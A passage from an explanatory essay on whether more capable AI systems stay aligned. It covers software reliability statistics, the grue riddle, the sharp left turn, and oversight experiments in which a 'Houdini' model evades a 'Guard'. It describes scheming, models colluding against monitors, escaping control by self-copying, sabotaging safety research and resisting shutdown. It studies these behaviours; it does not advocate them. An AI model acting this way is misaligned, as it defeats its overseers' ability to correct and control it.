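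In a follow-up 18 years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their basic message still held. Faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests, but engineers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the simulation and the program that checked the results. Alignment tests have a similar problem, because running the same test a thousand more times doesn't correct for evaluation awareness.

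The follow-up also treats careful development as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than as direct evidence of a particular low failure rate. This distinction fits the reply of Wrinch and Jeffreys. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) takes up the same idea and proposes to test a theory of certification in which engineers first assess their confidence that software is free of faults, then use that confidence to make a cautious prediction about its future operation.

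*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes how to make such predictions using only the beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as a 10% probability that the software has no faults. The assessor considers every way of distributing the remaining 90% over possible failure rates and uses the one that gives the worst forecast. The last row of the table applies the paper's formula to the 20 capability increases.

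| Starting beliefs | Next increase is harmless | Next 20 are all harmless | All future increases are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace: every value of *p* equally likely | 95% | 51% | 0% |
| 10% on the universal claim, the rest spread evenly | 99% | 85% | 70% |
| 10% on the universal claim, the rest distributed in the worst way | 95% | 48% | 10% |

For the next 20 increases, the worst distribution puts all 90% on a loss rate of about 7%. This rate is low enough that 20 successes could easily have happened by luck, but high enough that another 20 probably won't. For an unlimited future, the worst case is a loss rate barely above zero. Twenty successes are almost as likely at that rate as at a rate of exactly zero, so our confidence in the universal claim stays at its initial 10%.

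The assessor can do better if she has evidence against very low loss rates. Suppose she could show that capability increases either never reduce alignment or do so at least a fifth of the time. Even in the worst case, 20 successes would then raise her confidence that they never do from 10% to 91%. A theory of why capability gains might reduce alignment could therefore be more useful than many more tests, if it predicted that losses would be common.

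*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers autonomous vehicles that have operated safely in one setting and then move to another. If an assessor has good reasons to believe the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, the earlier record can support a cautious claim about safety after the change. This wouldn't help much with the trade-off debate, because the corresponding assumption would be that a more capable model is no less aligned than its predecessor, which is what the record is supposed to help us find out.

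### Shared methods

All the calculations so far treat the 20 cases as independent. Engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority answer. If each version makes an error once in a million runs, and errors are independent, two of three versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli report that when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

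AI models have even more in common, because a developer usually builds each model with many of the methods it used for the last one, and its competitors use similar methods. Suppose the 20 increases came from four training methods, five from each, and the five from each method either all preserve alignment or all fail to. We would then have only four independent cases, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 14% to 53%. Laplace's rule would give the next new method an 83% (5/6) chance of preserving alignment.

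Real cases probably fall somewhere between fully independent and perfectly linked, and it is hard to tell where. Even a weak link can matter. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between software failures could, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

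### Unpublished failures

The 20 cases would also have to be a fair sample of all the capability increases that developers attempted. Developers decide which models to release and which results to publish, and they have commercial reasons to prefer favourable results. Suppose 30% of capability increases reduce alignment. The chance that none of 20 randomly chosen increases would reduce it is less than 0.1%. But if developers publish every favourable result and only a tenth of the unfavourable ones, unfavourable results make up 4% of what they publish, and the chance that 20 published results are all favourable rises to 43%.

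Developers can be selective without hiding a whole model, for example by publishing only the accuracy score from the bias test BBQ. Academic research may be biased in the other direction, because a paper about a new way to reduce the safety tax is more impressive if the tax was large to begin with. We therefore can't work out how common losses are by counting the favourable and unfavourable results in published work.

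Software engineering never fully solved this problem either. In their 2011 follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had failed to document how well its methods worked, and called for ways to counter commercial incentives for secrecy. An AI developer could make its record more informative by listing every planned capability increase and alignment test in advance, then reporting all the results.

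### Repairs made until the tests pass

Developers also test models before release and change them when they find problems. If they keep going until a model passes, released models will have a perfect record partly because of this procedure. Suppose a model has become less aligned, the attempted repairs make no real difference, and each version has a 20% chance of passing the test by luck. A developer who tests five versions has a 67% chance of at least one pass.

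Many repairs work, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault. They say that running the program for a long time afterward seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. A developer who releases a repaired model after a short retest has not run it long enough to have that confidence.

Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious approach, which Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. After a failure and a repair, the assessor keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. In one of their examples, a program has to handle 4,602 requests without failing in order to meet its target. If it fails once, the total required rises to 9,229.

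Suppose 20 capability increases left alignment intact and a 21st reduced it, but the developer repaired the model before releasing it. Laplace's method then gives the next increase a 91% chance of being harmless before any repair, compared with 95% after 20 successes and no failures. The chance that the next 20 are all harmless falls from 51% to 27%. The single failure also makes the universal claim that capability gains never reduce alignment false, unless the claim allows time for repairs.

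Discarded attempts don't count against the weaker claim that capability gains never *have* to reduce alignment, because that claim requires only one way to reach each level of capability without reducing alignment. If the final tests are trustworthy, 20 repaired models show that such a way existed in all 20 cases. They don't show how long the search took or whether it would succeed for a model more capable than any of the 20.

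## Whether results carry over to more capable systems

The calculations for the 20 capability increases treat past and future increases as random draws from the same collection. But the claims in this debate also cover systems more capable than any that exist, and their greater capability might itself affect alignment. Similarly, a bridge that has carried 1,000 cars may still collapse under its first heavy truck, and sending another 1,000 cars across would give engineers little evidence about whether it will.

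### Grue emeralds and aligned models

In 1954, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) defines something as grue if it is green and was first observed before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and was first observed on or after that date. Every emerald observed before 2000 was both green and grue, so these observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds discovered later are blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from experience requires distinguishing properties that we can project onto new cases from those that we can't.

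A good record of alignment is ambiguous in the same way. It fits both "AI systems are aligned at every level of capability" and "AI systems are aligned until they are capable enough to do otherwise". If every model tested so far is below the level where behaviour would change, both claims predict the same results, and testing more models below that level would not help to tell them apart.

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks 2006) discusses several attempts to say what is wrong with "grue", such as that its definition mentions a date or that it isn't a natural property. These replies help less with AI. Nobody has reason to think an emerald's colour depends on when someone first saw it, but there is an obvious reason why a system's behaviour might depend on its capability. An employee who wants to embezzle money may keep honest books until she has sole control of the accounts. Similarly,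 a system with goals its developers don't share would gain little by acting on them while the developers could still catch and retrain it.

A change could also happen without any such calculation. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data but work out their answers differently, and can then behave differently on new data. Suppose one model has learned to do what users want, and another has learned to produce whatever a grader will accept. The two behave alike as long as the grader catches every mistake, but differ on the first task that is too hard for the grader to check. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing can't provide enough assurance about widely used general-purpose systems.

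### Reasons to expect alignment to keep up

Barak observes that more capable models have also been more aligned, and he gives a reason to expect this to continue. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he writes that developers can still improve models' alignment, even though models have arguably passed the point where people can reliably judge their answers. Alignment might have stopped improving there, because human feedback should become less useful past that point. Barak connects the continued improvement with having seen, as of March 2026, no very significant collusion or scheming (covertly pursuing long-term goals of one's own). If models don't cover for one another, developers can use one model to monitor another, and Barak sees reason to hope that this will last.

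Barak still considers the improvement too slow, since models sometimes behave dishonestly or find ways to score well without doing the intended task. In a discussion of the post, he suggested that each tenfold increase in capability calls for dividing the chance of an error by some constant. Suppose that constant is ten, but developers only halve the error rate each time. After three such increases, the error rate would be an eighth of what it was but 125 times what it should be, so alignment would have fallen further behind even though it improved at every step.

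Beren Millidge argues more generally in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Small children know what they want long before they can get it. In RLHF, the reward model is often a small addition to a much larger model, and it works fairly well even though developers put little effort into training it. A system that is unsure about an outcome can also be cautious and assume the outcome is bad, but it has no equally simple fallback when it is unsure how to achieve something.

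Millidge adds that people write about their values all the time, so a language model learns them mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text. If he is right, a system's grasp of what people want should extend to new situations at least as well as its skills do. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, his 2025 review of this dispute, Steven Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but knows he is against making one. People can therefore teach an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet.

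This is a good reason to doubt that a very capable system would misunderstand what people want, but a weaker reason to expect it to act on that understanding. Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habit. He also warns that a system trained hard to satisfy a reward model may find bad answers that the reward model rates highly.

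### Is the absence of scheming a trend?

Several people who responded to Barak's post denied that the absence of scheming was a trend. Researchers who worry about scheming expect it only from models that understand their own situation and can pursue goals over long periods. They would have predicted little or no scheming from weaker models, so finding none isn't evidence against their view.

One critic suggested treating the frequency of scheming as the product of four factors: how strongly an AI resists correction, how likely it is to have misaligned goals, how often it gets around its guardrails, and how well it reasons about its own position. Suppose the first three rise from 10% to 50% as models improve, while the fourth stays at zero. Scheming then stays at zero too. If the fourth factor later rises to 50%, scheming rises to about 6% of cases. Measuring only scheming would have given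 no warning of this, but measuring the four factors separately would have shown three of them rising.

Barak is not sure he agrees with this breakdown. He distinguishes scheming from ordinary failures, in which a model finds a loophole or sounds more confident than it is, because a model that fails in these ways is still responding to the task it was given. Such a model can still help check another model, while a schemer might collude with it. He agrees that developers have to keep looking for scheming, and warns that if models did begin to scheme, their alignment would become hard even to measure.

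Another objection is that developers train away whatever misbehaviour they notice, so each new model will look better whether or not they have fixed the underlying problem. Barak replied that people see the improvement in everyday use as well as in tests. His critics answered that everyday use can miss hidden misalignment too. Tests and everyday use are both better evidence about common faults than about rare, deliberate misbehaviour. Barak's evidence therefore supports forecasts about the next few models better than forecasts about systems that could scheme successfully.

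### How capability could increase misalignment risk

Ryan Greenblatt describes three mechanisms in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* One is that more capable systems are more likely to be "egregiously" misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. A system that can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down can more easily do this unnoticed. Greenblatt also expects future capability gains to come increasingly from reinforcement learning on long tasks and from designs in which a model passes its reasoning along as numbers that people can't read, both of which he thinks make misalignment more likely.

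This mechanism depends partly on how developers build more capable models. Greenblatt expects substantially lower risk if models keep reasoning in text that people can follow. The mechanism is therefore a better argument against the claim that capability gains never reduce alignment than against the claim that such reductions are always avoidable.

Another mechanism is that people give capable systems more to do. Companies mostly don't let AI run unsupervised where mistakes would be very damaging, because it isn't good enough yet. As it improves, they will have a strong commercial reason to run it on a huge scale, with wide access and few human checks.

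Greater skill would also make a harmful attempt more likely to succeed. A capable system could quietly weaken computer security or sabotage safety research while doing its assigned work. It would have a better chance of escaping its developer's control, for example by running copies of itself without permission. Even after escaping, it would need far more capability to outcompete humans and take over.

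Wider access and greater skill add to risk without adding to misalignment, though the mechanisms can also reinforce one another. In a reply to *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, one reader argued that people can oversee weaker systems fairly well, both in use and during training. But as the work becomes harder to check, people make systematic mistakes grading it, and training on those grades can make a model misaligned.

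Greenblatt gives rough estimates of the risk for a developer that makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment:

| What the AI can do | Risk, expressed as an equally bad chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Make AI research three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research ten times as fast | 5% |
| Fully automate AI research | 25% |

He calls these numbers very uncertain, and they are guesses rather than modelled estimates. But they show why experience at one level might mislead people about the next. If the first figure were simply the chance of a takeover, 399 out of 400 careless developers would get through that stage without one, and might conclude that their methods were safe.

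### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares makes a more dramatic prediction in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI will become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far beyond anything it was trained on, and that its alignment will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept eating and having sex to satisfy those desires rather than to spread their genes, and they invented condoms. They eventually became able to land on the moon, but were still motivated by the old desires.

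Soares thinks this happened for a reason that also applies to AI. Many tasks teach the same general lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making good plans, so training on almost anything pushes a system toward them, but nothing comparable pushes its goals toward the ones its developers prefer. And since a system can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, a better planner has more reason to get around any training that taught it to accept being shut down.

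*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the company Goodfire AI, describes this difference in more detail. Flawed training data might teach a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and correct it. Flawed data might also teach a model to be nice but to make people psychologically dependent on it. That desire doesn't make any simulation fail, and if the model notices it, the model will decide whether to keep it based on the desires it already has. A model that wanted to have the values its trainers intended would correct itself, but the trainers would first have to instil that wish accurately enough for it to prevail.

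This directly challenges Millidge, because it explains why a model that understands human values might still not adopt them. But it shows only that small errors in a system's goals don't correct themselves. Developers can look for such errors and correct them, which evolution never did.

Others dispute the analogy with evolution. Some argue that most people still want children and humans are far from extinct, so humans have stayed fairly well "aligned" with reproductive fitness. Another objection is that language models have already gained many unexpected abilities, such as translation, without losing what alignment training taught them. Defenders of the sharp left turn reply that these advances were small, and that the danger comes from many large ones arriving together.

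Byrnes also thinks evolution is a poor comparison, but he takes the worry seriously. He traces much of the disagreement between Soares and Millidge to how much an AI will do on its own. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can produce ideas, reject the bad ones and build on the rest. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering options its developers never considered. If people take part in every step, they can say what they want as each new option appears, and Millidge's optimism is easier to defend. If the AI works alone for a long time, goals that led to good behaviour in training may lead to unexpected behaviour. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, but he thinks the outcome depends partly on how much independence developers choose to give their systems.

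Soares predicted that scores on alignment tests would improve before the sharp left turn and give people a false sense of security, so Barak's observation fits Soares's view as well as Barak's own. Soares anticipated the complaint that this makes his theory impossible to refute. He admitted that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, and called this inconvenient. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. But he didn't say which thresholds, so it is hard to tell whether any result so far should count against his theory.

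### Do more capable models make more consistent errors?

The sharp left turn requires a system that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models' errors become more consistent as the models become more capable. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

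Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a bias of 4, so its squared error is 16, all from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half is correct on average, so its mean squared error is also 16, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

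The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions usually require more reasoning, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

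Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. The remaining errors became more consistent with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they became slightly less consistent or stayed about the same, and this result was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models learned to aim for the right point faster than they learned to move toward it reliably.

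Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The evidence for this is limited, because a wrong answer to a science question is usually a failure of capability, not of alignment. Incoherence is also measured as variance's share of the total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 16 to 2 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 20% to 60%.

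The researchers also believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they worry that consistent errors will dominate as models become more capable, because a better model will pursue the wrong target more precisely. The model that makes people dependent on it is an example of this. The study is therefore some evidence that capability alone doesn't make a system single-minded, but it doesn't resolve the concern about flawed training.

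When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Repeating a task can therefore reduce random failures but not a consistent preference for the wrong outcome, and it helps little when an action can't be undone.

### Can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

Barak's hopes for monitoring depend on whether an overseer can keep up with the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between a "Guard", which does the overseeing, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it. They rated each model's skill in both roles using Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

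1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Oversight has a 50% chance of succeeding when the two sides' game scores are equal, and a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. The study measured general capability by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, which reflect users' votes. It then plotted skill in each game against general capability and used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general capability.

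| Game | What the Guard has to do | How skill changed with general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden killer among its members | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Houdinis improved faster than Guards | 10.0% |
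| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly did | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random in Debate would be right half the time, which helps explain why its result looks much better than the others. In all four games, success generally became less likely as the gap widened.

These estimates already allow for dividing the gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours the overseer enough that a Guard is evenly matched with a Houdini 400 points more capable, and that both sides gain skill at the same rate as general capability. A single 400-point step then succeeds 50% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. If the game favours neither side, the single step succeeds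 9% of the time and the two steps together only 6%. Extra steps therefore help only when overseeing is easier than evading.

The Houdinis were instructed to be deceptive, so the study measures their ability to evade oversight, not their tendency to try. It doesn't show that more capable models are less aligned, but it suggests that developers may find it harder to tell whether such models are aligned, unless overseers improve at a similar pace. Small risks can also add up. If each new generation of models had a 10% chance of permanently escaping oversight, the chance that none would escape in seven generations would be only 48%.

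The games are also much simpler than real oversight. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis did better because their altered programs worked more often, not because they hid the malicious function better. In Wargames, a model only had to describe an escape to another model acting as narrator. The estimates also assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line. Engels and colleagues expect it to level off eventually in any game, as it does for perfect players of tic-tac-toe, and where it levels off could change the results completely.

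### What would make extrapolation more credible

People are confident that the next emerald will be green partly because they know that traces of chromium or vanadium give emeralds their colour, regardless of when they are discovered. A comparable explanation for AI would identify what produces a model's good behaviour and show that further capability gains leave it intact. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for research of this kind, on how patterns in the training data shape a model's internal structure and its behaviour on new data.

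Such an explanation would also have to pass tests that it could have failed, as Popper required. Much of the evidence in this debate fails to separate the two rival views:

| Possible result | If alignment keeps up with capability | If systems are aligned only until they can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Later models do better on alignment tests | Expected | Expected |
| Models answer moral questions well | Expected | Expected |
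| Models that couldn't scheme successfully don't scheme | Expected | Expected |
| Models that could scheme successfully, and know it, don't scheme | Expected | Not expected |
| A system stays aligned after working alone for a long time in unfamiliar fields | Expected | Not expected |

The last two results would be the most informative, but obtaining them could be dangerous. Researchers can test for them more safely by giving a model a fake opportunity in a sealed environment, provided the model doesn't recognise it as fake.

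Predictions should also hold across a real change in capability. Barak's claim that alignment kept improving after models outgrew reliable human supervision would be a good example if both sides accepted it. But some of his critics deny that anyone had predicted a plateau at this stage, since developers have used feedback from AI models alongside human feedback for years. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also disputes that models had outgrown human supervision. It argues that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing their work directly, which would mean that the important change in capability had not happened yet.

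The two sides could have avoided much of this argument by agreeing in advance on what would count as outgrowing human supervision and stating what each expected to happen afterward. Before training its next model, a developer could define that threshold, for example as the point where experts miss more than half of the serious errors planted in a model's work. It could then publish its forecast for alignment beyond that point and invite critics to publish theirs. Researchers could also practise on existing models, for example by fitting the lines from the oversight games using only the weaker half of the models and checking how well those lines predict the stronger half's results.

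## Testing the arguments that a trade-off is unavoidable

Showing that every way of aligning a capable AI system involves a trade-off requires a general argument that also covers methods nobody has tried. Several researchers have offered such arguments, some informal and others stated as mathematical theorems.

### Byrnes's four dials

In his 2021 post, Byrnes imagines a dial on an advanced AI system. Turning it one way makes the system safer but less capable, and turning it the other way does the reverse. He argues that every such system will have dials like this, and gives four examples:

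- Developers can test a system for longer before they deploy it. This catches more problems, but it uses staff, money and computing power that could have gone into training the next model.
- People can check a system's plans before it acts. The system is then safer but slower, and it can't carry out plans that nobody understands.
- Developers can limit a system's resources. With unfiltered internet access, money and extra computers, a system can do more, but a misaligned one can also do irreversible damage sooner.
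- Developers can make a system more cautious about laws and social norms. It will then do fewer dangerous things, but it will also pass up some actions that would have worked very well.

Byrnes concedes that some testing increases capability, because developers learn how their system behaves. If two weeks of testing reveal faults whose repair makes a system more useful, and a third week reveals only rare safety problems, then only the third week involves a trade-off.

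Byrnes wanted people who dismissed alignment proposals merely because they involved a trade-off to ask how large it was. He wasn't arguing that safe AI is hopeless. He would reject a proposal only if the safe system could never match the unsafe one, even with extra time and money, and was also too weak to help with research on making more powerful systems safe. Otherwise, he wanted the trade-off, or "alignment tax", to be as small as possible. One reader objected that a low tax isn't the only goal, since governments can more easily enforce a safety measure if outsiders can check whether a developer is using it. Byrnes agreed that this matters, but expected more people to evade a high tax than a low one, even with good enforcement.

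Two of the dials, human checks and limited resources, reduce the harm a misaligned system can do, but they don't make a system more inclined to do what people intend. If developers knew that a system was aligned, they could turn both dials most of the way toward capability. These examples support a trade-off between capability and misalignment risk, at least while developers are uncertain, but they don't show that an aligned system has to be less capable. The dial for laws and norms comes closer to showing this, because an aligned system has to give up any illegal shortcut if its developers intend it to obey the law.

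*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, calls trade-offs of this kind "omnipresent" in engineering. It gives the example of a simple control system for an industrial plant, which performs less well on average if engineers design it to withstand the worst disturbances. But according to the survey, researchers still understand little about such trade-offs in language models.

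### Ruling out every counterexample

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi analysed Byrnes's reasoning soon afterward and pointed out that a list of examples is a bad way to show that something is inevitable, because its author may have picked convenient ones. But Shimi thought the argument was better than it looked, because Byrnes's examples are four places where a trade-off could arise in any alignment proposal, rather than four particular proposals that involve one. Every developer has to decide how long to test, for instance. However, Byrnes gives no argument that at least one of these trade-offs *must* arise every time.

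To fill this gap, Shimi turned to theoretical computer science, where researchers often prove that no algorithm can perform a certain task. Nancy Lynch, who surveyed a hundred such proofs about networks of computers, recommended alternating between trying to prove a task impossible and looking for an algorithm that can do it. The reason one algorithm fails may apply to all of them, and a gap in the proof may suggest one that works. She reported that her intuitions about the outcome had been wrong about half the time.

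A counterexample to Byrnes's claim would be a system for which everyone, including the people most worried about safety, agrees that no further precautions are needed. Shimi sorts the possible counterexamples into two types and gives a reason to exclude each:

| Why further precautions would be pointless | Why Shimi excludes this case |
|---|---|
| They can't catch the problems that matter. A superhumanly deceptive model, for example, might pass any test. | People worried about safety would then say that nobody should build or release the system, which is a bigger trade-off. |
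| Everyone is completely certain that the system is safe. | This is wildly improbable, and Shimi knows of nobody who expects it in the near future. |

Shimi doesn't claim this is a proof, because nobody can yet define the terms formally. He says a critic could break the argument by showing that the examples all come from one narrow kind of proposal, finding a counterexample that fits neither type, finding a flaw in the reasons for excluding a type, or producing a real case of a type he excluded.

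A counterexample could fit neither type. Suppose another month of testing would reveal a few more faults, but all too minor for anyone to think they justify even a day's delay. Everyone would agree to stop, even though more testing would catch something and nobody is certain that the system is perfectly safe. Some trade-off remains, but it is smaller than any reasonable tolerance. Shimi's argument for excluding the second type also has a weakness. Uncertainty explains why people will want costly precautions, but a system could be both aligned and as capable as any other without anyone being certain of it.

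### The best system under a restriction

A more precise argument starts from the fact that a developer who insists on alignment is choosing from a smaller set of systems. The fastest left-handed runner in a country can't be faster than the fastest runner overall, and can only tie if one of the fastest runners is left-handed. Similarly, let *T* be all the systems a developer could build, *S* the ones that are aligned enough to be acceptable, and *C*(*x*) the capability of system *x*. Then:

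max *C*(*x*) over *S* ≤ max *C*(*x*) over *T*

The two sides are equal only if at least one of the most capable systems in *T* also belongs to *S*.

Suppose a developer could build any of six systems:

| System | Tasks solved, out of 100 | Situations in which it would try to do as intended, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 99 |
| 2 | 72 | 97 |
| 3 | 80 | 96 |
| 4 | 85 | 90 |
| 5 | 88 | 93 |
| 6 | 91 | 70 |

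Without any restriction, System 6 is the most capable choice. If the developer requires a system to do as intended in at least 92 situations, the best choice is System 5, which solves three fewer tasks than System 6. If the developer requires 95, the best choice is System 3, which solves 11 fewer. If the developer requires only 65, System 6 is acceptable, so the restriction doesn't reduce the number of tasks solved.

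So the inequality proves that a restriction can't raise the best achievable score, but not that a restriction must lower it. If System 6 did as intended in 97 situations, none of these three requirements would lower the best achievable score. Someone who says the trade-off is unavoidable has to show that the most capable system is never among the acceptable ones, which is what the two sides disagree about.

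Every system here is on the Pareto frontier except System 4, which System 5 beats on both measures. By definition, a developer who moves from one system on the frontier to another gains on one measure and loses on the other. This doesn't show how steep the trade-off is. If a single system were best on both measures, it would be the entire frontier, and there would be no trade-off.

### Developers who fall short of the best

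The usual reply is that developers never find the most capable system, so a restriction can improve what they do find. Suppose a developer was about to build System 4 because it most resembles the company's last model. A rule that requires 92 situations excludes System 4, so the developer looks further and builds System 5. The rule lowers the best available score from 91 to 88, but raises the score the developer actually reaches from 85 to 88. A stricter rule that required 95 would have limited the developer to a score of at most 80.

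This is how a negative alignment tax can exist despite the inequality, as it did when people preferred InstructGPT to the pretrained GPT-3. But the gain might not last, because a developer that has learned how to build System 5 could drop the rule and use that knowledge to look for System 6. To show that there will still be no trade-off, an optimist needs to explain why the rule would keep helping as developers get closer to the best system.

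In one narrow problem, researchers can calculate how close current methods come to the best possible result. Many alignment methods are designed to get a high score from a reward model while staying close to the original language model. Closeness is usually measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, and notes that without this limit nobody can tell whether current methods are nearly optimal. One simple method, best-of-N, has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It came close to the limit in tests on safety and summarising text.

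The reply that developers are far from the best is therefore weaker for this problem. But a model can change a lot and get better at its work, so distance from the original model doesn't measure lost capability. The result also doesn't show how far developers are from the frontier in the table of six systems.

### "For almost any safe agent"

*There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, a short online post, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on there being a single best system. It proposes that for nearly every goal and nearly every agent that achieves it safely, some other agent would achieve more of it unsafely. In the example above, System 6 is that other agent for each of the other five systems. The post contains no proof, only the expectation that someone could define the terms precisely and show that the claim holds under fairly weak assumptions.

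Even if every safe agent has a more effective unsafe alternative, every unsafe agent might also have a more effective safe one. Suppose effectiveness has no upper limit, safe agents score 1, 3, 5 and so on, and unsafe agents score 2, 4, 6 and so on. Both claims are then true, and a developer who accepted only safe agents could still reach any level of effectiveness. The first claim implies that safety requires giving up much effectiveness only if there is a ceiling on what safe agents can do, or a large gap between each safe agent and its unsafe alternatives.

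Whether the claim holds for "almost any goal" also depends on what the goal is. If the goal is to do what the developers intend, and they intend the agent to be safe, an unsafe agent achieves less of it. The claim is more plausible for simpler goals, such as making money, where an agent can gain by ignoring everything else.

One reader thought the post missed the hardest part of the problem. He or she suggested that every agent is essentially safe below some threshold of capability, probably not far above that of an average human, and that the share of unsafe agents grows as capability rises past it. Safe agents would then become harder to find, but they could still exist.

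### Incomplete objectives

The theorems that people cite for an unavoidable trade-off are more rigorous, but each depends on particular assumptions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a robot whose instructions leave out some of what a person cares about. In one of their examples, the designers of a recommendation system value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure.

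Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is 18. As the system works on its two targets, revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5. If it continues, revenue and engagement will end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about when this kind of decline has no limit. It requires two conditions:

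1. If the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. For example, more revenue is worth less and less compared with what people have to give up for it.
2. At least one thing that the instructions leave out can fall far enough. In the example, the floor of zero limits the damage.

Under these conditions, true value eventually falls below any given level, for every incomplete objective and every method of maximising it. But the theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the robot pursues it to the limit.

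Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the result can change when these assumptions do. If the robot has to leave everything its instructions omit unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. People can also keep updating the objective to cover whatever they currently care about most. This works if they intervene often enough and the robot never wastes resources, for example by destroying diversity without gaining any revenue. With both safeguards, the process leads to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each would be hard to build.

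A restriction can look harmful or beneficial here, depending on the measure. If the recommendation system has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and engagement to only about 3.7 each. Its score on its own objective then falls from 14.1 to 7.5, which looks like a large alignment tax. But the total value rises from 14.1 to 19.5, so its designers are better off. The system's objective is also the same throughout, so greater capability makes its existing misalignment more harmful without making it less aligned.

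A newer theorem extends this concern to catastrophes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximise a fixed score based only on outcomes. They compare two extremes. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen score might rearrange the whole world to raise it. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it is much worse than what the useless robot would produce.

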